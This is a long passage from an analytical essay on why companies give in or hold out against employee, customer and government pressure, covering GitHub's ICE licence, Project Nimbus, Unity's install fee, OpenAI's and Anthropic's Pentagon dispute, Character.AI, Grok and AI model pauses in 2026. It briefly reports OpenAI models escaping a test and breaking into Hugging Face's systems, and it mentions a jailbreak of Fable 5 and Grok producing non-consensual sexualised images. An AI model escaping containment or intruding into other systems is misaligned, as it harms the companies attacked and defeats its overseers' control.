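
Microsoft had far more to lose than GitHub did. Its own ICE contracts were worth over $8 million, and it had a $479 million Pentagon contract, which about 50 of its employees had protested that February. It was also competing for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract Google had abandoned, and won it on October 25, 2019. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had responded to the February protest by saying the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Cancelling the ICE licence would have publicly contradicted that position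 while the Pentagon was choosing a supplier.

Even a slight fear of this kind is enough to outweigh $200,000. If cancelling had created a 1 in 2,400 chance of losing the $479 million contract, the expected loss would have equalled the value of the ICE licence. Friedman had a motive to blame the parent company in front of angry staff, but the leaked answer isn't the only evidence for this explanation. The public memo also said GitHub used "the same overarching policy framework as Microsoft" for government sales.

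Chef, a smaller software company, had decided a few weeks earlier not to renew its own ICE contract. It had no parent with Pentagon contracts to protect, which fits the explanation. The comparison is only weak support, however, because a former employee, Seth Vargo, had protested by deleting code he had written for Chef's users, a more direct disruption than anything GitHub's staff did.

Employees asked again for the ICE contract to be cancelled in June 2020, on the same day that Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police. Friedman refused. "Picking and choosing customers is not the approach that we take," he told them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *After GitHub CEO backs Black Lives Matter, workers demand an end* (2020). Microsoft had just done that by ruling out facial recognition sales to police departments, which also answer to elected governments. But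 no police department lost a service because of that promise, whereas ICE would have lost software it was using. Other agencies could have read the cancellation as a warning about their own contracts.

ICE later became a bigger customer for Microsoft. The agency more than tripled the data it stored in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in the six months to January 2026, according to a Guardian investigation that Singh summarised for Reuters.

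### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a much larger contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government, including its defence ministry, with cloud computing and AI tools. The contract is usually valued at $1.2 billion for both companies over seven years, and the split between them is not public. Google's internal forecasts were higher. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reported that Google expected $1.26 billion for itself over seven years, including sales to local governments and health care providers. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reported another estimate of $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, which included private customers such as banks.

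| Basis | Amount per year | Share of Alphabet's 2021 revenue | Share of Amazon's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the $1.2 billion | $86 million | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| All of the $1.2 billion | $171 million | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Google's $1.26 billion forecast | $180 million | 0.07% | – |
| Google's $3.3 billion forecast, over five years | $660 million | 0.26% | – |

Nimbus was peripheral to Google's business by any definition. Four months before Google announced the deal, its lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned that Israel could use the service to violate human rights in the West Bank, and that this could harm Google's reputation. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, recommended keeping AI tools from the Israeli military. Google had imposed similar limits in other countries but did not in Israel.

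Opposition inside Google grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at two offices. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired around 50 workers for taking part in protests. In October 2024 it banned unauthorised posters and whiteboard messages. In Luders's terms, Google was lowering its disruption cost by removing protesters and making it harder for others to organise.

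One explanation is that Google was protecting its business with every government, not just Israel. The New York Times reported that the Nimbus contract gave Google credibility with military and intelligence customers, and Roberto González, a professor who studies tech companies' military work, said Google had shown that it was "open for business". It needed to show this because it had left Project Maven. Google later became one of four suppliers to a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, according to *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). An equal share of the maximum would be $2.25 billion, almost twice what Google expected from Nimbus.

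The terms of the Nimbus contract may be another reason. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, republished by The Wire, found that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' own rules. A company that restricted it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials asked for these terms partly because they feared the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders.

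Sources conflict on this point. The New York Times reported, based on internal Google files, that Israel had accepted the company's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service. The later investigation is probably more reliable, because it used a finalised version of the contract. A lawyer from Israel's finance ministry also said in 2021 that the companies could not cut off the government. Google has declined to say which demands it accepted, and EFF, a digital rights group, has criticised it for leaving the contradiction unresolved.

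By 2024, the penalties may have been reason enough for Google to refuse the campaign's demands. But they don't explain why Google agreed to them in 2021, when it could still have declined the contract. Its cloud business was struggling to catch up with Amazon's and Microsoft's, and it wanted government customers. The terms in effect protected Israel against a future employee campaign, and accepting them reportedly helped Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract.

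This explanation is less certain for Amazon. Its cloud division was already a major government supplier, and no comparable internal forecasts have become public. Amazon also kept its pause on police use of face recognition throughout, so it was not trying to keep every product available to every government customer.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender but still sold cloud services to the Israeli military under separate contracts. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it (Microsoft, 2025).

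Employees and outside activists had been campaigning for months to get Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted Nadella's speech at the annual developer conference in May and got into company president Brad Smith's office in August. Microsoft fired two employees over the office protest.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff on September 25 that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had found support for parts of The Guardian's report in Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, without looking at the customer's data. Smith added that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

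Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could stop the services it connected with surveillance and keep providing the rest to the Israeli military. Other governments could assume they would keep their services as long as they followed the terms. If Microsoft had dropped the Israeli military entirely because its staff objected to the war, any army fighting an unpopular war would have had reason to worry about losing its services too.

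A company can also use the same rule to keep a customer. According to Singh, when The Guardian reported in February 2026 on ICE's growing use of Azure, Microsoft said it did not believe the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft confirmed that it provided ICE with cloud-based productivity tools.

GitHub would have found it harder than Microsoft did to divide its contract, because it sold ICE a general tool for writing software, and the same licence could support deportations or investigations of child abuse. Google and Amazon would also have found it harder, because the Nimbus terms rule out the step that Microsoft took.

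Microsoft's partial concession still lost it business. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

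Microsoft did not back down. Its investigators looked into other Israeli units, and the head of Microsoft Israel left after the inquiry. In June 2026 the company announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new ways for employees to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). European law may have mattered as much as the protests. Some of the data was on servers in the Netherlands, and Globes reported that Microsoft feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe. Google and Amazon had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to avoid that risk.

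### When a small concession is expensive

These contracts suggest a first amendment to the claim: a small contract can be expensive to drop if other customers would treat the decision as a precedent. The concession cost is then

C = r + q × G

where r is what the company would lose on the contract itself, G is the other business that the precedent puts at risk, and q is the chance of losing it. For GitHub, r was tiny and G included all of Microsoft's government sales. For Google, G was much larger by 2024 than when it left Maven.

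A company can reduce q by giving up only part of a contract and pointing to a rule that most customers don't break. Letting a contract expire, as Google did with Maven, can also reduce q, because no customer loses a service it has already paid for.

A company can always say that it fears a precedent, so the amendment is only useful where there is evidence for that fear besides the refusal itself. Friedman's answer to staff and the Nimbus terms are good evidence that customers' wider reactions mattered. Microsoft's loss of Israeli cloud business makes the fear more credible, but only for the customer it had cut off. No other governments are known to have left Microsoft over the cutoff, so a company may easily overestimate q, much as Southern shopkeepers overestimated the cost of desegregation.

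### Unity's per-install fee

Unity sells a game engine, the software that developers use to build and run video games. Developers had paid a subscription for each person using the engine and owed no royalties. On September 12, 2023, Unity announced that from January it would also charge a fee each time someone installed a game that had passed certain thresholds. For developers on the Pro plan, the thresholds were $1 million in revenue over the previous year and a million installs in total. The fee would apply to new installs of games already on sale.

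Installs are a poor guide to income, particularly for free phone games that earn a few cents from most players. A hypothetical game on the Pro plan might earn $1.5 million a year and gain 20 million new installs, spread evenly over the year and all in rich countries. Unity's rates ran from 15 cents per install for the first 100,000 each month down to 2 cents per install beyond the first million. Before any discounts, the developer would have owed $880,000, or 59 percent of the game's revenue.

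Developers were furious. Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, said it would move its next game to another engine unless Unity fully reversed the change, and later switched to the free engine Godot. A group of mobile studios turned off Unity's advertising services in their games. This could hurt Unity sooner, because a studio can replace an ad network fairly quickly, while changing engines halfway through a project can mean rebuilding much of the game. Advertising and related services supplied about 61 percent of Unity's 2023 revenue of $2.2 billion, and tools for making games supplied the rest.

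Ten days after the announcement, Unity apologised and narrowed the fee. It exempted games made with existing versions of the engine, users of the free plan and any game earning under $1 million a year. It also capped the fee at 2.5 percent of a game's revenue. The hypothetical developer would have owed at most $37,500 on a game made with the new version, and nothing on one made with an existing version. John Riccitiello, the chief executive, left in October.

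In September 2024, a year after the angriest protests had ended, Unity's new chief executive, Matt Bromberg, cancelled the fee for games altogether. He said that Unity could not pursue its mission in conflict with its customers. Unlike Google's promises, which weakened once the pressure had passed, Unity's concession grew, probably because developers choose an engine for each new game and could choose a competitor long after they had stopped complaining.

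Cancelling the fee changed how Unity charged for a core product, so the claim predicts that the company would have resisted. The case is a weaker counterexample because the fee was new, and cancelling it gave up income Unity hoped for rather than income it already had. Unity also raised subscription prices when it cancelled the fee, by 8 percent for Pro and 25 percent for Enterprise, which recovered some of the money in a way developers disliked less.

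### YouTube's advertisers in 2017

Advertisers had forced a change to YouTube's main business six years earlier. In February 2017 The Times of London reported that well-known brands' advertisements were running beside extremist videos, so the brands could be helping to pay the people who posted them. The British government and The Guardian suspended their advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon, Walmart and PepsiCo soon did the same. Analysts at Nomura Instinet estimated that Google could lose $750 million that year, equal to about 9 percent of the $8.15 billion that YouTube earned from advertising in 2017.

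Google apologised within days. It promised to hire more reviewers and gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared. In April YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018, after a second scandal over videos involving children, it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. YouTube said that 99 percent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 over the previous year.

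Small video makers therefore bore much of the cost. YouTube gave up very little revenue by dropping their channels from the advertising programme, and doing so made its ad space more attractive to the advertisers that had left. YouTube's ad revenue rose 37 percent in 2018. The concession cost may well have been negative, even though the change affected the source of nearly all its revenue.

### Customers who can leave

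The second amendment is that paying customers can change a company's core business if they can take their money elsewhere, because losing them threatens the same revenue the company hopes to protect by refusing. Unity could not keep its fee without risking the subscriptions and advertising sales it already had from the customers who would pay the fee.

Customers can't make a company give in if too few of them leave, as happened in the advertiser boycott of Facebook. It also matters whether the customers are the ones campaigning. Facebook could win back advertisers without satisfying the civil rights groups that had organised them, but Unity's developers were both the campaigners and the customers, so Unity could not win back their business without dealing with their complaint.

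## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and side products at AI companies

People who pay for ChatGPT can switch to a competitor, much as developers who used Unity could. A campaign urged them to do so in early 2026, after OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract on terms that Anthropic had refused.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth roughly $200 million, according to Fortune (2026), and the military was already using its AI model, Claude. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic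 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court's account of the dispute.

The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits a lot of surveillance. Government agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that feeding that data to an AI system would in practice amount to mass surveillance.

President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

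### The backlash against OpenAI

According to Townhall, almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same demands that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he shared Anthropic's limits, which made OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon look worse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the contract on March 7.

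Customers also objected to the contract. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT had started weeks earlier, over a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a pro-Trump political fund. The contract brought the campaign far more attention, and by early March the organisers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. They counted anyone who cancelled a subscription, signed up on the campaign's website or shared its message, so the total includes many people whose participation didn't reduce OpenAI's revenue.

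On February 28, the day after the deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, according to Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. The usual daily change was about 9 percent. New downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent that day while Claude's rose 51 percent, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US free app chart.

These one-day changes do not show how much money OpenAI lost, because deleting an app does not cancel a subscription and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI did not publish the number of cancellations. The dispute had also just given Anthropic a week of publicity, so the boycott may not account for all of Claude's rise.

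### What the contract was worth

OpenAI has not disclosed the value of its classified agreement. The best available guide is its June 2025 Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. That maximum is about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, or 1 percent of the $20 billion annual rate it reached by the end of that year. The classified agreement is therefore peripheral to OpenAI's business unless it is much larger than the 2025 contract.

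ChatGPT subscriptions, by contrast, are core revenue. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers at the time. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so losing about 830,000 subscribers, less than 2 percent of the total, for a year would have cost OpenAI as much as the whole $200 million. If all 1.5 million people in QuitGPT's count had been paying subscribers who cancelled for a year, the loss would have been $360 million. Certainly not all of them were, but OpenAI couldn't know in the first few days how many were.

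OpenAI was also more exposed to a boycott than Facebook had been in 2020. Facebook could sell a departing advertiser's space to someone else, but OpenAI had no similar way to replace the revenue from a cancelled ChatGPT subscription.

### What OpenAI changed

Altman apologised for how "sloppy and opportunistic" the deal had looked, and on March 2 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had agreed to add to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the relevant parts of both versions:

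| Subject | Published terms, February 28 | After the changes of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | Same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, within the limits of existing law | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Personal data bought from companies | No mention | The ban includes deliberate tracking with such data |
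| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | No mention | No service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Same |

The change on purchased data is the most valuable, because it rules out something the law allows. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance using AI and that the update addressed them, according to TechRadar. But he said people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

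It is less clear how much the new wording would achieve in court. It bans only intentional surveillance, and an agency that collects Americans' messages while targeting foreigners could call that collection incidental. The ban also begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what is already illegal, although the sentence on purchased data makes that reading harder to defend. The exclusion of the NSA does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" it.

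Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's later agreement with the Pentagon lacked. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses could weaken the guarantee. The Intercept (2026) was more suspicious, writing that OpenAI's muddled public statements raised questions about how far it would go for the government.

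The weapons clause did not change. It applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they later change. The published text supports this only partly, because it cites the current directive on autonomous weapons by date but ties the main prohibition to whatever the rules require. OpenAI relies more on a practical limit. It supplies its models only through the cloud and says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.

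OpenAI made a real concession, but it kept the contract and gave up no known revenue. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic, so it had good reason to be flexible. QuitGPT's supporters wanted more than a clearer clause on surveillance, and Kalinowski resigned five days after the changes. The changes also did not alter the model. OpenAI had said from the start that it would not give the Pentagon versions with the "guardrails off", and the changes only limited what the Pentagon could do with the versions it had.

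### What Anthropic risked

Anthropic took a much larger risk than OpenAI, and no campaign had asked it to. In March its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao said hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk from Defense Department work alone. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February, so even a $2 billion loss would have been about 14 percent of that.

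Rao had a motive to give a high estimate, since Anthropic was asking the court to stop the harm. But nobody knew at first how broadly the penalty would apply. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, because Nvidia also does business with the military.

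In this dispute, the customer applied the pressure. Based on revenue alone, Anthropic should have given in, because accepting the customer's terms would have cost it no obvious revenue, while refusing put billions at risk.

Anthropic may have refused the terms out of conviction, which may also have motivated William Craig in Northern Ireland. It also has a reputation for caution that helps it recruit researchers and win customers, and accepting the terms could have damaged that reputation. Claude's sudden popularity suggests that the reputation was valuable, but Amodei could not have counted on that popularity when he refused.

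Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, argues that the dispute has no real hero. The Defense Department had used Claude widely, and Anthropic had integrated it with products from Palantir, which works extensively on surveillance. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic rejected military work, but it doesn't explain why the company would risk so much over two remaining limits.

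Anthropic's direct loss was small. Government contracts supply less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), though the figure is presumably lower because of the dispute. The greater danger is still that other customers will stay away. Anthropic warned investors in October that customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

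### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Lin found that the department wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and could not give a basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

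A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took nearly the opposite view of the same risk. It voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

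On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

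### Sora 2

The demands in three disputes over consumer products were closer to those campaigners make about new models, because people objected to what the AI produced or who could use it.

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns written descriptions into video with sound, on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. Users quickly filled the app with copyrighted characters and dead celebrities. During October, OpenAI agreed to give rights holders more control over their characters and stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. It also strengthened its protection of living people's likenesses after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Film studios, estates and actors could plausibly sue, and OpenAI could meet their demands by changing its filters and permissions.

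On November 10 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 from public release. The group had no comparable legal claim, and OpenAI refused. In December OpenAI expanded its plans for Sora, announcing that Disney would license more than 200 characters for it and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it was closing Sora. The app shut down in April, and the Disney investment never went ahead. Public Citizen had asked for the closure, but its request probably wasn't the reason for it. OpenAI was moving computing power to coding tools and business products, and Sora had become expensive and less popular. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app had earned only about $2.1 million from purchases, less than 0.02 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

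Sora cost far more to run than it earned, so the concession cost was negative, and closing it would have saved OpenAI money even without a campaign. It is the only one of the three cases in which a company withdrew a model, and also the one in which campaigners have the weakest claim to have caused the result.

### Character.AI's bar on minors

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, such as film heroes or invented friends. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day, and the company would gradually lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

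Open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product, but the company said minors made up less than 10 percent of its roughly 20 million monthly users. It was on track for about $50 million in annual revenue, so if minors had brought in as much per person as adults, barring them from chat would have put up to $5 million a year at risk. Minors probably brought in less, since teenagers are less likely to pay for subscriptions, though the company also lost people who might have become paying adults. Even so, a loss of several percent of revenue would be proportionally far larger than Google's loss from leaving Maven.

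Character.AI faced a much more serious legal threat than Google had. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued that September, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. The day before Character.AI announced its bar, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

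A single large verdict could have cost Character.AI more than it earned from minors in a year. If Congress was likely to ban the service anyway, the company also gave up less by acting first. Public Citizen welcomed the decision with the headline "Character.AI Is Right (Belatedly) To Bar Children From Using Its Chatbots". In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

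Unlike the other companies, Character.AI had already tried changing a model. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more cautious version for teenagers. The lawsuits and criticism continued, and a year later the company took away teenagers' access instead. Neither step required Character.AI to make its product more cautious for adults, who supplied most of its revenue, because they kept their own version throughout.

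### Grok's editing of images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

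Grok is xAI's flagship model, but image editing was one of its many features, and xAI did not report how much revenue the feature brought in. The first restriction, on January 9, 2026, had some commercial value because X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this "insulting" to victims.

Governments had stronger means of pressure than the victims and campaign groups. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that lets it fine a company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom can also ask a court to block the company's service. California's attorney general opened another investigation on January 14. Later that day X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing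 clothes such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal.

Image editing might well have attracted some subscribers, but xAI could not expect it to earn enough to justify losing sales in whole countries or risking a fine of that size. xAI conceded within about three weeks, whereas Amazon took two years to pause police use of Rekognition. Officials' power to block sales of everything else xAI offered in a country mattered more than the number of people protesting.

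The restriction did not remove Grok's ability to produce sexualised images of people. In tests after the announcement, Reuters reporters found that it still often did so, even when they warned that the subjects had not consented. X had announced limits on user requests but had not mentioned retraining the model.

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer such limits, because they can apply a filter, an age check or a contract clause to one feature, group or country. Retraining a model may change it for every customer and make it worse at tasks nobody objected to. But a company can also relax a filter later without building anything new, which is a drawback for campaigners.

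## Demands to stop new AI models, and the releases held back in 2026

Complaints about Sora, Character.AI and Grok mostly concerned what a product did or who could use it. Other campaigners have asked AI labs to stop building or releasing their most capable models. Labs held back several such models in 2026, mainly because of their own tests, a series of security incidents and one government order. The campaigns had at most an indirect effect.

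One event influenced much of what followed: in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The demands and delays came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask the labs to stop |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners |
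| June 9 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for wider use |
| June 12 | The US government restricts access to both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| July 29 | News outlets report a petition by more than 1,000 lab employees for ways to slow AI development |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some internal work on its unreleased model Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in part of its training |
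| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 25 | OpenAI discloses incidents on government websites and, within hours, pauses training again |
| September 28 | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits ask a California court to halt new models at five companies |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### What campaigners asked for

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing frontier AI and to help end the race to build it. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a smaller request, that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs agreed to do the same. DeepMind told reporters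 that safety was a top priority, but neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

DeepMind would have given up very little by agreeing to Trazzi's request, because its promise would have taken effect only if every major rival stopped too, so it would not have lost customers to them. But a few hunger strikers could not do DeepMind much harm, so it could turn down even a small demand, as Facebook had in 2020.

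PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. At some protests it has asked for much less. In June 2025 it demonstrated outside DeepMind's London office because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety results at the same time. PauseAI called that a broken promise and wanted Google to publish such results whenever it releases a model. Google said it had kept its commitments.

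The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees of the AI labs. More than 1,000 had signed by July 29, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and the count later passed 1,100. The signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI development done largely by AI systems. They did not ask any company to delay a particular model.

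OpenAI said it agreed that the industry might need to pace development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the story appeared.

Unlike the petition over Project Maven, this one had signatories who help to run the companies. Labs could also support it with little risk to their business. If governments slowed every lab at once, none would lose business to the others, and until then each could carry on as before. One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

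Anthropic's record shows that it is easier for a company to support a joint pause than to promise one alone. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In June it called for a global pause. The two positions are consistent, but the promise Anthropic dropped could have required it to give up sales alone.

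In a lawsuit dated November 12, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI ask San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI business, from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*). The title of the plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), sounds somewhat narrower because it refers to advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Either version would affect the labs' flagship models, and so their core revenue.

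The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their property, including computers. They also say the dangers of AI have forced them to divert resources from other work. That claim matters because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can count. The law does not provide for damages, so the risk to the companies is a court order.

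The companies did not respond to the Associated Press on the day of the filing, and no judge is known to have ruled on the request. OpenAI released its next flagship model five days after the filing.

### Anthropic's partner programme and the June order

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before any of these 2026 campaigns began. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations got access for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). A week later it launched two successors. Mythos 5 was again for vetted partners, but Fable 5 was for broader use and had extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

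Anthropic's own judgement of the model's hacking ability best explains the restriction. No government order or staff revolt is known to have preceded it, and the hunger strikes had ended months earlier without a concession. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release too.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the restriction, since a model with few users needs less computing capacity and scarcity attracts attention. But outsiders took the danger seriously too. In May, New York's financial regulator warned the firms it supervises to prepare for frontier models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout, so the restriction cost it much less than a cancellation would have.

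The government order harmed Anthropic more. On June 12, three days after the launch, US officials citing national security told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It disputed the basis for the order, saying the technique had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. According to Faegre Drinker, most of what is known about the order comes from Anthropic.

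Whatever the officials' reasons, Anthropic wanted to sell the models and stopped because the government told it to. In February it had refused the Pentagon's contract terms at great risk to its business, but that refusal was lawful, whereas breaking export controls is a crime.

Both models were still off on June 16, but access later returned. By then every other lab had seen officials shut down a flagship model within days of its launch. Even without a threat from Washington, that would have raised the disruption cost for any lab considering releasing a model that might alarm the government.

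### OpenAI's August pauses

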